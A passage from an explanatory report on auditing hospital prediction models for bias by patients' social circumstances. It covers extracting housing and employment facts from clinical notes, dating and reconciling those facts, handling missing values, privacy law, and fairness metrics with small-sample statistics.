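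The scores pool all 19 categories, so they don't show whether SODA is worse at recognising mentions of housing in Black patients' notes. The annotators marked only 129 mentions of living conditions in all 629 notes, compared with 1,998 of tobacco use. The patient counts are also puzzling, because the race groups add up to 149 and the sex groups to 122, although the test set has 126 notes.

Yu and colleagues also ran SODA on the notes of about 20,000 patients with lung, breast or colorectal cancer. They calculated the share of each group with at least one extracted mention of a given topic, which they call the extraction ratio.

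| Subject | White | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living conditions | 50% | 64% | 46% |
| Financial constraint | 30% | 42% | 28% |
| Transportation | 31% | 43% | 28% |
| Employment | 88% | 92% | 86% |
| Marital status | 91% | 96% | 89% |

More Black patients may have had such problems, or clinicians may have asked them about these subjects more often. The researchers cite studies of housing discrimination and transport problems among Black Americans, but say further work must establish whether the ratios reflect real differences. SODA's errors could also explain the ratios. If SODA wrongly extracts more items from Black patients' notes in this larger group too, some of the extra mentions are not actually in the notes.

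### Checking the extractors against patients' answers

Two newer studies compared extracted values with patients' survey answers. This is a harder test than comparing them with annotators' labels, because a problem the patient reported counts as missed even if the clinician never wrote it down.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system*, tested SODA on 414 patients at the same Florida health system. SODA identified none of the 22 patients who reported unstable housing, none of the 53 who reported trouble with transport, and 16% of the 177 who reported financial difficulty. The researchers reviewed 60 missed cases across six subjects and could clearly attribute only four to the extractor. In others, the patient had given the clinic a different answer, or the note and the survey measured different things.

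The extractor and the survey agreed about equally often for Black patients and others, for men and women, and for patients over 65 and younger ones. The differences were significant only for physical activity by race and social connection by age. With nine topics and three comparisons, there were 27 tests, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. Equal agreement is also little reassurance when the extractor misses every case, as SODA did for housing, where its recall was zero in every group.

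The study's planned sample was half Black, to make such comparisons reliable. Lower response rates and missing records reduced the share to 23%, or about 94 people.

In *Performance of 4 Methods to Assess Health-Related Social Needs*, Vest, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied 1,252 primary care patients in Indianapolis, 48% of them Black. In a detailed questionnaire, 533 reported unstable housing. A rule-based extractor that searched a year of the patients' notes found only 6% of these 533, though 86% of the patients it flagged had reported unstable housing. Its accuracy on housing and legal problems differed by race and ethnicity. With recall this low, it performed poorly for every group, and only slightly better for some than for others.

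Vest and colleagues also tested the short screening questionnaire built into Epic's record software. It found 62% of the patients with unstable housing, but it missed a larger share of older patients with housing problems than of younger ones, and its accuracy on housing differed by gender. An auditor who switched from notes to questionnaires would therefore still have to check for unequal errors between groups.

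Programs that infer social needs from coded records can have the same problem. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, a 2026 review, describes one program that performed worse for non-white and Hispanic patients than for white patients, and another that showed no meaningful difference between groups.

### Few studies report errors by group

*Beyond metrics to methods* (Farrag, Soliman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 studies that used modern language models to extract social facts from notes. Only about ten (24%) assessed fairness across demographic groups. None of the studies described above compares an extractor's performance across patients' preferred languages, so the gap in the invented interpreter example remains untested.

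Privacy rules can prevent researchers from checking whether extraction errors differ between groups of patients. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* (2026) describes a project on frailty and similar conditions in which the hospital data's controllers didn't let researchers link patient identifiers to the notes. The team therefore could not measure its software's performance by ethnicity, language or any other patient characteristic.

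The results by patient group also come mostly from older models. Sakib and colleagues tested open models from 2024, Guevara and colleagues used a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and SODA uses an older type of model related to BERT. Newer models have been tested for accuracy on social facts, but the main results pool all patients. When Dogan and colleagues ran o4-mini on SHAC, drug use was its weakest category, with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.74. They didn't separate drinkers from other patients, so the scores can't show whether o4-mini makes the same mistake as Llama. Wang, Kabir and colleagues tested GPT-5 and began with a pool of patients balanced by sex, race, age and insurance, but their final test was small and had few passages for each group.

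The closest recent evidence is about extracting symptoms rather than social determinants. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B had a precision of 0.95 for both men and women, while a much smaller Llama model had an F1 of 0.83 for Asian patients and 0.89 for Black patients. Some of the groups were very small.

The hardest problem to solve is that some groups have few patients. Guevara and colleagues' cancer test set included eight Black patients and one Hispanic patient. If an extractor's recall is around 80%, measuring it to within ten percentage points takes about 60 true cases in each group. At a hospital where 3% of patients have a housing problem in their notes, annotators would have to read the notes of about 2,000 randomly chosen patients per group to find that many. A keyword search would be faster, but it may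 miss the same cases as the extractor.

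## Building one record per patient from many notes

An extractor outputs values for one note at a time, but an auditor needs one row for each prediction the AI made. *Leveraging Natural Language Processing to Augment Structured Social Determinants of Health Data* (Lybarger, Dobbins and colleagues, 2022) covers more than 3.3 million notes from 2021 on 225,089 University of Washington patients, or about 15 per patient. Only 13% of the notes were social history entries or had a social history section. To fill one row from many notes, the auditor has to decide which notes to include, how to date the facts in them, and which note to believe when two disagree.

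### How far back to look

A short time window leaves out patients with no recent notes, and a long one includes problems that have ended. Ralevski and colleagues studied housing among pregnant women in a health system covering seven American states, using notes from the 12 months before conception. All 500 patients in their first batch had a housing code or the word "homeless" somewhere in their records, but only 295 had any note from those 12 months.

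The codes had no such time limit. Of the 109 patients whose notes showed stable housing, 11 also had a code for unstable housing, probably from an earlier period. An auditor who ignored the dates of the codes would put all 11 in the wrong group.

Housing can change several times within a year. In *Assessing longitudinal housing status using Electronic Health Record data*, Chapman, Cordasco and colleagues (2023) asked 61 American veterans with a history of homelessness to list every change in their housing over two years. Twelve reported episodes of unstable housing, which lasted 3 to 667 days (median 91). *The effect of a Veterans Affairs rapid rehousing and homelessness prevention program* used a much shorter window and selected veterans who had signs of unstable housing in the calendar month before each start date. Marriages and jobs usually last longer, so an auditor can reasonably choose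 a different window for each attribute.

### When the fact was true

A note's date shows when the clinician wrote it, which may be long after the situation began. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) describes software that uses an LLM to arrange events from mental health notes on a timeline. Human reviewers found at least one timing error in 50 of 52 notes. In 175 cases, the software assigned a fact to the admission when it was already true before the patient arrived. Most of these facts were about medicines, but 24 were personal details. A second LLM that checked the output missed 169 of the 175 errors. *SynthEHR-Eviction* reports that models also confused past and current evictions when the note only implied the timing.

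Copied text makes information harder to date. University of Washington staff copy a patient's social history entry from visit to visit and edit it, so Lybarger and colleagues used only the latest version for each patient, which could still contain outdated sentences. A program can search earlier notes for the same sentence and store the dates when it first and last appeared.

### One patient under three rules

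Suppose an invented patient has three notes that mention housing:

| Date of note | Text | Extracted value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | "Lives in own apartment" | Stable |
| 2 April | "Evicted, staying in a shelter" | Unstable |
| 6 June | "Lives with sister" | With relatives |

She leaves hospital three times that year, and each time a model predicts whether she will return within a month. The auditor, working in December, could fill the housing field by any of three rules:

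| Rule | Prediction on 1 February | Prediction on 20 April | Prediction on 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest note of the year | With relatives | With relatives | With relatives |
| Any adverse mention in the year | Unstable | Unstable | Unstable |
| Status on the prediction date | Stable | Unstable | With relatives |

The latest note would help a social worker find out where the patient is living now, but an audit that used only that note would miss her shelter stay. Under the "any adverse mention" rule, she counts as unstably housed on 1 February, two months before the note about the shelter. Lybarger and colleagues applied this rule to homelessness, counting any patient with a positive mention during the year, and justified it by the short period. The rule suits an auditor who wants to know whether a model works for people with any recent experience of homelessness.

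An auditor who wants to know how the model treats people who are homeless at the time of prediction needs the third rule, which uses the most recent value from on or before the prediction date. That value is still an estimate, because the shelter note was 18 days old on 20 April and the patient might already have moved to her sister's. The auditor could set a limit, such as 60 days, after which a housing value becomes "unknown".

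A later note might clarify a patient's housing status by giving the date she moved. The auditor can use that note because the audit uses housing status only to group patients, and the model never receives it. But patients who return to hospital have more notes, so in an audit of a readmission model, using later notes would let readmission influence who counts as homeless. Repeating the audit with only the notes available on the prediction date would show how much this affects the results.

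Ralevski and colleagues combined the first two rules. They searched the notes with four methods and kept the most recent note each method flagged. Three of the methods flagged only notes about unstable housing, past or present, so they could select a note about a shelter even if a later one described a new apartment. The fourth flagged any mention of housing and could have found the later note.

### Conflicts within a note, a day or a month

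A single note can also describe a change in a patient's situation. *Using Large Language Models to Annotate Complex Cases*, the earlier version of the same study by Ralevski, Taiyab and colleagues, gives the example of a woman whose mother had thrown her out "at that time" and who was staying with an ex-boyfriend. The human reviewers labelled her housing as currently unstable, while GPT-4 labelled it as unstable in the past. The researchers had already added a definition of past instability to GPT-4's prompt because it had confused past and current instability before.

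GPT-4 found 92% of the notes that described current or past instability, compared with 70% for people on their first reading. However, 15% of GPT-4's positive labels were wrong, compared with 3% of people's. The comparison may favour GPT-4 because, before settling the final labels, the researchers used its output to look for notes that people had missed.

Chapman and colleagues used ReHouSED, a rule-based extractor for veterans' notes, and set rules for resolving conflicting housing information within and between notes. ReHouSED originally prioritised mentions of stable housing over mentions of homelessness in the same note. The researchers changed this so that a current stay in a residential treatment programme for homeless veterans took priority and counted as unstable housing. If a patient had several notes on one day, they labelled the day unstable when at least half of the notes with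 a clear housing status indicated unstable housing, so a tie counted as unstable.

A month counted as unstable only if at least half of the patient's visits that month showed housing instability. A veteran with two visits that mentioned a shelter and three that didn't mention housing would count as stably housed for that month. This rule can miss unstable housing in patients who visit often for other reasons.

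### When notes and coded fields disagree

Martin, D'Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Social Determinants of Health from Inpatient Electronic Medical Records*, compared notes with coded fields for hospital patients in Calgary. They developed their software on 8,999 admissions from January 2019 and tested it on 8,839 from January 2018. Of the patients whose notes said they lived alone, 12% had a partner according to the coded marital status.

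Extraction errors can't explain most of that 12%, because the software's precision for living alone was 98%. Some of the coded fields may have been out of date, and some patients may have been separated or had a spouse in a nursing home. The audit table should therefore keep marital status and living arrangements in separate fields. The software was less precise for retirement (88%) than for unemployment (96%).

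The two sources can also identify mostly different people. Lybarger and colleagues found 11,567 patients with a sign of current homelessness in 2021. Of these, 64% had it only in coded or other structured fields, 32% only in the notes, and 4% in both. An auditor who required both sources, rather than accepting either, would have a homeless group of about 460 instead of 11,567. The overlap was small partly because the structured data included many patients with no social history text, but it was still only 5% among patients who had such text.

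*The effect of a Veterans Affairs rapid rehousing and homelessness prevention program* required both kinds of evidence so as to leave out patients without a real housing problem. Chapman and colleagues measured what each choice costs by comparing the records with the veterans' own accounts, month by month:

| Evidence accepted as unstable housing | Unstable months found | Stable months wrongly marked |
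|---|---|---|
| Notes | 42% | 12% |
| Diagnosis codes | 30% | 14% |
| Notes or any structured source | 64% | 29% |
| Notes and a structured source | 30% | 6% |

Stable months far outnumbered unstable ones (962 to 114), so even the strictest rule marked many stable months as unstable. By these figures, only about 37% of the months it marked were unstable by the veterans' own accounts. The veterans' memories may account for some of the mismatch, and all of the percentages are rough because only 12 people were unstably housed.

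The auditor can make such choices reversible by recording where each value came from, alongside the date and supporting words saved during extraction. The row for 20 April would hold "unstable", "extracted by software from an emergency note", "2 April", and "Evicted, staying in a shelter". Values from human annotation, software, diagnosis codes and neighbourhood statistics need different source labels so that a later user can exclude any of these sources.

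### Why silence is not a "no"

A note with no mention of housing, like a missing Z code, may only mean that nobody asked. Chapman and colleagues initially counted days without a clear housing note as stable. The veterans made 796 visits while unstably housed, and ReHouSED marked only 20% of these as unstable. When the researchers kept only visits with a clear housing status in the notes, the figure rose to 69%.

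Their published rates allow a closer look at the silent visits:

| | During unstable housing | During stable housing |
|---|---|---|
| All visits | 796 | 4,932 |
| Visits with a clear housing status in the notes | 228 (29%) | 749 (15%) |
| Visits without one | 568 | 4,183 |

Clinicians recorded housing status about twice as often when it was unstable, but at most of those visits they still omitted it or left it unclear. Patients were unstably housed at 14% of all visits and at 12% of visits without a clear housing record. The lack of a clear record was therefore very weak evidence of stable housing, at least in this group, where everyone had experienced homelessness.

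A patient's own answer isn't a perfect standard either. Wang and colleagues, who tested the Florida extractor SODA against a confidential survey, counted a problem as present if any note from the year mentioned it and absent otherwise. Because SODA found no housing problems, this rule would have classified every patient as stably housed. But patients' own answers were also inconsistent. Only three of the 22 patients who reported unstable housing in the confidential survey had also reported it in the hospital's questionnaire, and another 26 had reported it only in the questionnaire. Wang and colleagues did not account for timing, so some of these patients may have moved between the two surveys, and others may have been more willing to report unstable housing in one than in the other.

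### Three treatments for missing values

The simplest way to handle missing values is to record them all as "no problem". This gives every patient a value and keeps the groups large, but it puts patients with undocumented housing problems into the comparison group. It is most defensible when a clinic asks every patient the same question and staff reliably record the answer.

Keeping "unknown" as a separate group avoids that error. The auditor reports the model's error rate separately for patients with stable, unstable and unknown housing. The unknown group is hard to interpret because it mixes housed and homeless patients, and some may be there only because they rarely see a doctor. But an unusually high error rate in that group is a warning that the model may work poorly for patients the hospital knows little about.

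A third option is to estimate the missing values. In multiple imputation, a statistical model estimates each patient's probability of unstable housing from other information, such as age, diagnoses and earlier addresses. A program then fills the gaps at random according to those probabilities, repeats this to make perhaps 20 complete tables, and runs the audit on each. The audit's margin of error then includes the spread of the 20 results, which reflects the uncertainty about the missing values.

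Standard versions of this method assume that, among patients who look alike in the recorded data, those with a missing value are as likely to have a problem as the others. The veterans' visits show how that assumption can fail. Among visits with a clear housing status, 23% took place during unstable housing. A crude estimate would apply that share to the visits whose notes gave no housing status, when the true figure for those visits was 12%. Recording the missing values as "no" would assign unstable housing to none of them. Better predictors could improve the estimate, but an auditor can't tell from the notes alone whether they have.

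A hospital could instead contact a random sample of patients whose notes don't mention housing. This would show how common housing problems are among them, although not everyone will answer. Chapman and colleagues, for example, approached 188 veterans to recruit the 61 in their study.

### Who gets written about

Missing values wouldn't distort comparisons so much if they fell evenly across patients, but the chance of having a social fact on record depends heavily on which clinic a patient visits. Lybarger and colleagues counted the progress notes in which their extractor found social facts:

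| Specialty | Notes with a social history section | Notes with employment | Notes with living status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family practice | 5% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Internal medicine | 8% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| Dermatology | 24% | 9.6% | 1.8% |
| Cancer and blood diseases | 18% | 6.1% | 4.1% |
| Psychiatry | 18% | 7.1% | 5.4% |
| Geriatric medicine | 21% | 2.6% | 6.3% |

A psychiatry note was 27 times as likely as a family practice note to yield a living status. The extractor read only social history sections, so it may have missed what family doctors wrote about housing elsewhere in their notes. Even so, psychiatric patients would be overrepresented among patients with an extracted living status. If a model made more errors for patients with mental illness, an auditor could mistake that for an effect of housing.

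Useful notes can also be easy to overlook. Of the 539 notes that Ralevski and colleagues selected for review, 102 came from emergency clinicians and 38 were records of telephone calls. *Linking Electronic Health Records and In-Depth Interviews* paired women's own accounts with notes by physicians, nurses and social workers, and an early review found work history, money problems, isolation and childhood trauma in the notes. The review didn't compare the three professions, but a hospital could do so by counting extracted facts per note for each role, provided its audit table records who wrote each note.

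An "any adverse mention" rule is more likely to put frequent visitors in the adverse group, because clinicians have more chances to ask about a problem and record it, and the extractor has more chances to make a mistake. In Chapman and colleagues' study, veterans who had been unstably housed had 7.0 visits a month, compared with 5.1 for the others.

A language barrier can reduce both a patient's contact with the health system and the detail in each note. *Quality of Serious Illness Communication with Hospitalized Limited English Proficient Patients* found that patients with limited English more often had no earlier diagnoses in the health system, which leaves less history to search. In *Lost in translation*, a study of German ambulance records for children, 20.0% of the 45 foreign-language patients had none of the studied medical details recorded, compared with 3.2% of the 1,365 German speakers.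 Those details were about illness, so the gap for social facts could be larger or smaller.

Litzau, Turner and colleagues (2018) are more optimistic in *Obtaining History with a Language Barrier in the Emergency Department*. Medical students watched doctors take histories, including social histories, from English- and Spanish-speaking patients. This tests what doctors learn from a patient, but doctors may not write all of it down. Martin and colleagues found more than twice as many people with a language barrier in Calgary's notes as in its coded fields, so even identifying these patients can require the notes.

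The evidence on race is mixed. Akinwunmi and colleagues found more social codes for non-White and Hispanic children, but couldn't tell whether these families had more problems or clinicians were more likely to record them. *Exploring the Patient's Lifeworld* found personal details in the hospital admission notes of 69% of Black patients and 63% of White patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

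Some entries also record a clinician's opinion of the patient. *A large language model-based approach to quantifying the effects of social determinants* found that liver transplant assessments more often included suspicions of dishonesty, and doubts about whether caregivers could cope, when patients hadn't disclosed their race. An auditor who treated those doubts as a lack of family support could carry an assessor's bias into the audit.

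### Privacy and the legal basis

Combining several social facts can identify a patient even without a name. Three housing values, six employment values, five family situations, ten age bands and two sexes make 1,800 combinations. In a table of 1,000 patients, many would have a combination that no one else in the table has, and a neighbour might recognise a homeless former cook with a nine-year-old son. Using wider age bands and fewer fields lowers the risk. The supporting quotations can be the most revealing, so a hospital can keep them in a separate file that fewer people can open.

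Removing identifiers from notes also removes some evidence of patients' social circumstances. When Ralevski and colleagues gave GPT-4 de-identified notes, its recall for mentions of housing fell from 78% to 70%. It is therefore better to extract the values inside the hospital, then remove identifiers from the finished table.

Asking every patient for consent would protect their choice but could leave a very selective sample. In *Do patients want clinicians to ask about social needs*, 218 of 1,868 clinic patients (12%) consented and took part. But a patient who mentions an eviction to a doctor may not expect it to appear in an audit file. *Clinician and Patient Perspectives on the Exchange of Sensitive Social Determinants* (DesRoches, Wachenheim and colleagues, 2024) found that patients worried about how others would use their social information, though less so if they trusted the clinician.

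The US health privacy law, HIPAA, lets a hospital use its own records to assess and improve the quality of care without asking each patient, but it has no separate permission for bias testing. Research normally requires the patient's authorisation or a waiver from a review board. Ralevski and colleagues obtained a waiver because the board judged the privacy risk to be minimal. To share data under HIPAA's "Safe Harbor" method, a hospital must remove 18 kinds of identifier, including exact dates. *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* (2026) used hospital data that was released this way and also required a signed agreement. An auditor can replace the date of each note with the number of days before the prediction, which keeps the information used by the conflict rules.

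The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection, which will usually cover social facts from a medical record. *Improving Social Determinants of Health Documentation in French EHRs*, by a team in Nantes, cites the regulation as the reason for building a public dataset from physician-written artificial histories and translated American ones.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the provider of a high-risk AI system process specially protected data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Before using this data, the provider must establish that other data, such as artificial or anonymised records, wouldn't be enough. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. The permission covers only the provider, so a hospital that audits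 a product it bought needs another legal basis under the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to organisations that use AI systems. A hospital should check the outcome of that proposal before relying on it.

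## Auditing predictive models by social group

An auditor can use a table with one row per prediction, each including a dated housing or employment value, to compare how often a model is wrong for each group. The calculations are simple, but deciding which errors matter and finding enough patients to measure them are harder.

### Choosing the model and the harm

An audit begins with a particular model and how the hospital uses its output. Suppose a model predicts which patients will return within a month, and a nurse phones everyone it flags. A patient flagged by mistake gets an unneeded call, but a patient the model misses gets no help. The audit should therefore focus on the false negative rate (FNR), the share of patients who had the outcome but whom the model didn't flag. If the hospital used the flag to keep patients in longer, false positives would matter more.

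*The ethics of data mining in healthcare* calls this choice of measure a policy decision, because the trade-offs differ between uses such as critical-care triage and screening. In *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes for heart failure*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2026) chose the false negative rate because a patient the model misses may go without closer monitoring, follow-up or social support.

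Some hospitals use scores only to rank patients, for example to fill 100 places in a home-visit programme. For this use, *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* favours measures that need no cut-off. One is the cross-group AUC, the probability that a random patient who had the outcome in one group ranks above a random patient who didn't in another group. Suppose homeless patients who will return to hospital rank above housed patients who won't 65% of the time, while housed patients who will return rank above homeless patients who won't 80% of the time. Homeless patients will then lose places they needed.

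Hospitals can use a model for years without checking it for bias. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* looked at four common readmission models, all available for more than a decade, and found that they had undergone little or no evaluation for bias.

The auditor should decide how to define the groups, and how to treat old and unknown values, before looking at the model's errors. An auditor who tries five definitions and keeps the one with the widest gap between groups will often report a gap that arose by chance.

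### Error rates and calibration

A model is calibrated for a group if its risk estimates match what happens to that group. Among patients given a 20% risk, about 20% should have the outcome. A model can pass this test for every group and still have very unequal error rates. In this invented example, the model gives each patient a risk of either 10% or 40%, and the hospital flags those at 40%:

| | Stable housing | Unstable housing |
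|---|---|---|
| Given a 10% risk | 800 | 50 |
| Of these, returned | 80 | 5 |
| Given a 40% risk | 200 | 50 |
| Of these, returned | 80 | 20 |
| False positive rate | 120 of 840 (14%) | 30 of 75 (40%) |
| False negative rate | 80 of 160 (50%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |

The estimates are exactly right in both groups. More of the unstably housed patients are at high risk, so the model flags more of them, including more who do not return, and misses fewer of those who do. *KAISEN* (2026), a framework for subgroup audits, points out that calibration and error rates measure different things.

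One equation links the measures, where p is the share of the group that has the outcome:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − FNR)

Precision is 40% in both groups of the example, but the outcome rate p differs (16% against 25%), so the groups can't have both the same FPR and the same FNR. When outcome rates differ between groups, no model that makes errors can satisfy an auditor who demands equal precision, FPR and FNR.

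*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* found that, in Maryland and Florida, false positive rates were higher for Black and low-income patients, while false negative rates were higher for white patients and patients who were not low-income. Whether Black and low-income patients are worse off depends on what happens after a model flags a patient.

Net benefit is one way to bring the consequences into the calculation:

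net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

N is the number of patients in the group, and t is the risk at which the hospital considers a call just worthwhile. A hospital willing to make four wasted calls to reach one patient who would return has a t of 20%, so each wasted call subtracts a quarter of what a useful call adds. The net benefit is 0.125 per patient in unstable housing (0.20 − 0.30 × 0.25) and 0.05 per patient in stable housing. Patients in unstable housing gain more than twice as much from the model, although their false positive rate is nearly three times as high. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* recommends that evaluations report net benefit and the clinical consequences of errors, along with calibration and FNR for each group.

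Researchers often summarise calibration as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort patients into bins by predicted risk, measure the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the share who had the outcome, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. *KAISEN* warns that bins of equal width can bias the result, and also reports a version with equal numbers of patients per bin. Neither version works well for a small group. If sixty homeless patients are split equally into ten bins, each bin has only six patients, and chance alone will produce large gaps. Comparing the group's average predicted risk with the share who had the outcome is cruder, but the result varies less by chance.

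### Fifty homeless patients

The approximate 95% margin of error for a rate p measured in n patients is:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Suppose an audit includes 50 homeless patients who didn't return to hospital, and the model wrongly predicted that 15 of them would. The false positive rate is 30%, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 50), or about 13 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 17% to 43%. If the rate among 100 housed patients is 10%, the gap is 20 points with a margin of 14. A gap therefore probably exists, but the audit can't measure it precisely, since it could be as small as 6 points or as large as 34.

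To narrow the margin of error on the 30% to five percentage points, an auditor would need about 323 homeless patients who didn't return. *Using natural language processing to identify the status of homelessness* searched the notes of 206,993 seriously ill patients in one large health system and found 1,737 who were homeless or unstably housed, or 0.84%. At that rate, the auditor would need the records of about 38,000 patients to find 323 who were homeless, and more to find 323 who also didn't return.

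False negatives are harder still to measure, because usually only a minority of patients have the outcome. If ten homeless patients returned and the model missed three, the FNR is again 30%, but the plausible range runs from about 11% to 60%. (The simple formula is unreliable for so few patients. That range comes from the Wilson method, which copes better.)

When a measure has no convenient formula for its confidence interval, auditors use the bootstrap. A program draws patients at random from the audit table, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a new table of the original size. It recalculates the measure on the new table, repeats both steps perhaps 1,000 times, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. If some patients have several admissions in the table, the program should draw patients rather than admissions, because one person's admissions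 tend to resemble each other.

### Combinations of attributes

Average error rates can conceal a problem confined to one part of a group. Liu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, tested models that predict dementia a year ahead in Olmsted County, Minnesota. They scored each model by its balanced error rate, the average of the FPR and FNR, which is 0.5 for random guessing. They ranked people by the HOUSES index, a measure of socioeconomic status based on a person's own home, and compared the lowest quarter with everyone else. These are the results for one of the four models:

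| | Lowest quarter | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Women | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.46 | 0.39 |

The whole gap for poorer people comes from men, for whom the model did worse than chance. In the combined row, this looks like a moderate problem for poorer people in general.

Crossing attributes quickly shrinks the groups, though. Splitting the 50 homeless patients evenly by sex raises the margin of error on a 30% rate from 13 to 18 percentage points. Three housing values, four racial groups, two sexes and three age bands make 72 cells, most of which would be nearly empty.

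Making many comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm. With 40 comparisons at the usual 5% level, about two gaps will look significant by chance alone. *KAISEN*, which covers 15 patient attributes, first tests each gap by shuffling the group labels among patients with the same outcome, to see how often chance produces a gap at least as large. It then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. For 40 comparisons, the correction finds the highest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05 × k / 40 and accepts only the gaps up to that rank. This limits the expected share of false findings among the accepted gaps.

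Liu and colleagues used the same correction, but their significance results are still hard to trust. For one model, they report a significant difference between balanced error rates of 0.30 and 0.33, although the interval around the second figure runs from 0.18 to 0.49. Their tests probably treated the 1,000 bootstrap samples as 1,000 independent observations. Testing that way makes almost any difference significant, because researchers can always draw more samples without adding patients.

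### SLOGAN and the search for hidden groups

An auditor can also have software look for the patients a model serves badly. Ovalle, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing Algorithmic Fairness in Machine Learning for Health with Severity-based LOGAN*, built a tool called SLOGAN that sorts patients into clusters and looks for clusters in which a model is much less accurate for one group than another. It chooses the clusters C that minimise:

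L_c + λL_b + γL_s

- L_c measures how much the patients within each cluster differ. It comes from k-means, a standard clustering method, which SLOGAN applies to numerical representations of the patients' notes.
- L_b is the gap in accuracy between two groups, such as patients with and without diabetes, inside each cluster. The weight λ is zero or negative, so a wider gap lowers the total and SLOGAN favours clusters with wide gaps.
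- L_s penalises clusters in which one group is sicker than the other, as measured by SOFA, a score of organ failure. Its weight γ is zero or positive.

SLOGAN adds the last term to an earlier tool, LOGAN, to avoid reporting gaps that exist only because one group was more seriously ill. But the published formula compares the groups' total SOFA scores rather than their averages, so it also penalises clusters where the groups differ in size.

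Ovalle and colleagues used MIMIC-III to audit a model that predicts death in hospital. Overall, the model was right for 75.0% of patients with diabetes and 84.1% of those without, a gap of 9.1 percentage points. In the SLOGAN cluster with the largest gap, the figures were 54.5% and 91.7%, a gap of 37.1 points. The largest gap was 28 points with LOGAN and 20 with plain k-means. Across 12 attributes, the gap averaged 34.2 points in the clusters SLOGAN flagged and 21.5 in those LOGAN flagged.

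The test set had only 309 patients, and about 15% of them, or roughly 48, were in the flagged clusters for diabetes. The smallest groups that could give 54.5% and 91.7% are 11 and 12 patients, and the real ones can't have been much larger. SLOGAN also searches for wide gaps, and the researchers picked the weights that produced the widest. In groups this small, such a search would find large gaps even if the model's errors were random. A flagged cluster is a reason to test the model on new patients, but it is weak evidence of bias until someone does.

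SLOGAN is one of the few audits to draw on social facts from notes. The researchers used a program called medspaCy to extract anything related to social determinants from the social history and other sections. The 12 attributes in their results are diabetes, chronic illness, negative descriptions of the patient, three kinds of insurance, speaking English, male and female sex, white and Black race, and being both Black and female. None of the groups is defined by housing or employment.

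The social facts appear mainly in an analysis of the words that characterised each cluster. The cluster with the smallest gap had "home", "children" and "sibling" among its top 20 words, while the cluster with the widest gap had only "parent" among words of this kind. The researchers interpret this as a possible difference in social support. But the text also included family medical history, and they had replaced "mother" and "father" with "parent", so the word could just as well come from a record of a father's heart attack.

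### Audits by county and census tract

Most published audits by social group use neighbourhood-level measures. In *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction*, Yang, Kwak and colleagues (2023) studied 42,665 adults in intensive care, using MIMIC-IV, a newer release of the Boston hospital's database. They linked patients' zip codes to county statistics, avoiding smaller areas so that nobody could identify a patient. They then trained models with and without the county data to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and death within a year.

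The county data didn't make the predictions more accurate. A model predicting readmission from coded hospital data had an AUROC of 0.67 with or without them. In All of Us, a national research database with patients from more than 35 hospitals, the AUROC stayed at 0.60. Some models became better calibrated. Adding one set of county statistics to all the hospital data cut the calibration error for deaths in hospital from 0.11 to 0.03 and the false positive rate from 9% to 4%, but the model then missed more deaths.

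The same statistics were more informative when used to define audit groups. The readmission model had higher false positive rates for older, Black and female patients, as earlier research would suggest. The rates were also higher for patients from areas where incomes were low, many adults hadn't finished high school, or many people commuted by public transport. Yang and colleagues suggest that patients in the areas with the most public transport commuters probably have no car and so have trouble reaching care, though they say this needs testing.

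County figures can't show what causes the gap in the model's performance, because everyone who lives in Boston gets the same figures, those for Suffolk County. The gap could come from anything else that differs between Boston and its suburbs. The paper also reports its main results separately for each attribute, so they don't show whether the model did worse for white patients in poor counties or for Black patients in rich ones.

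Later audits have used census tracts, which are much smaller. *Unmasking Societal Biases in Respiratory Support for ICU Patients* (2025) compared groups on eight tract-level measures, including employment and reliance on food stamps. *EchoQA* (2025) also used tract-level measures, to audit language models that answer questions about heart scans. It summarises bias as the average difference between each group's F1 score and the overall score, which can understate a large gap for one group. If three groups score 0.80, a fourth scores 0.60 and the overall score is 0.75, the average difference is only 0.075.

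### Measures based on a patient's own home

The HOUSES index, which Liu and colleagues used, is closer to a fact about the patient. It uses public property records to rate a home by its value, floor area and number of bedrooms and bathrooms. But it doesn't record the patient's own circumstances, so a lodger in an expensive house would be counted as wealthy, and someone living in a car has no home to rate.

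*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* summarises an early audit that used the index, in which Juhn and colleagues (2022) tested models that predict asthma attacks in children. One model's balanced error rate for children in the lowest quarter of the index was 1.35 times the rate for the others. In the training data, 41% of poorer children had no entry for asthma severity, compared with 24% of better-off children. Missing information could well explain the worse predictions, although the study didn't test whether filling the gaps would improve them.

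The ratio is based on very few children. The test group had 15 from the lowest quarter, eight of whom had an attack, and the model predicted three of those attacks. If it had predicted one more, the ratio would have fallen from 1.35 to about 1.19, below the 1.25 that auditors often treat as the limit.

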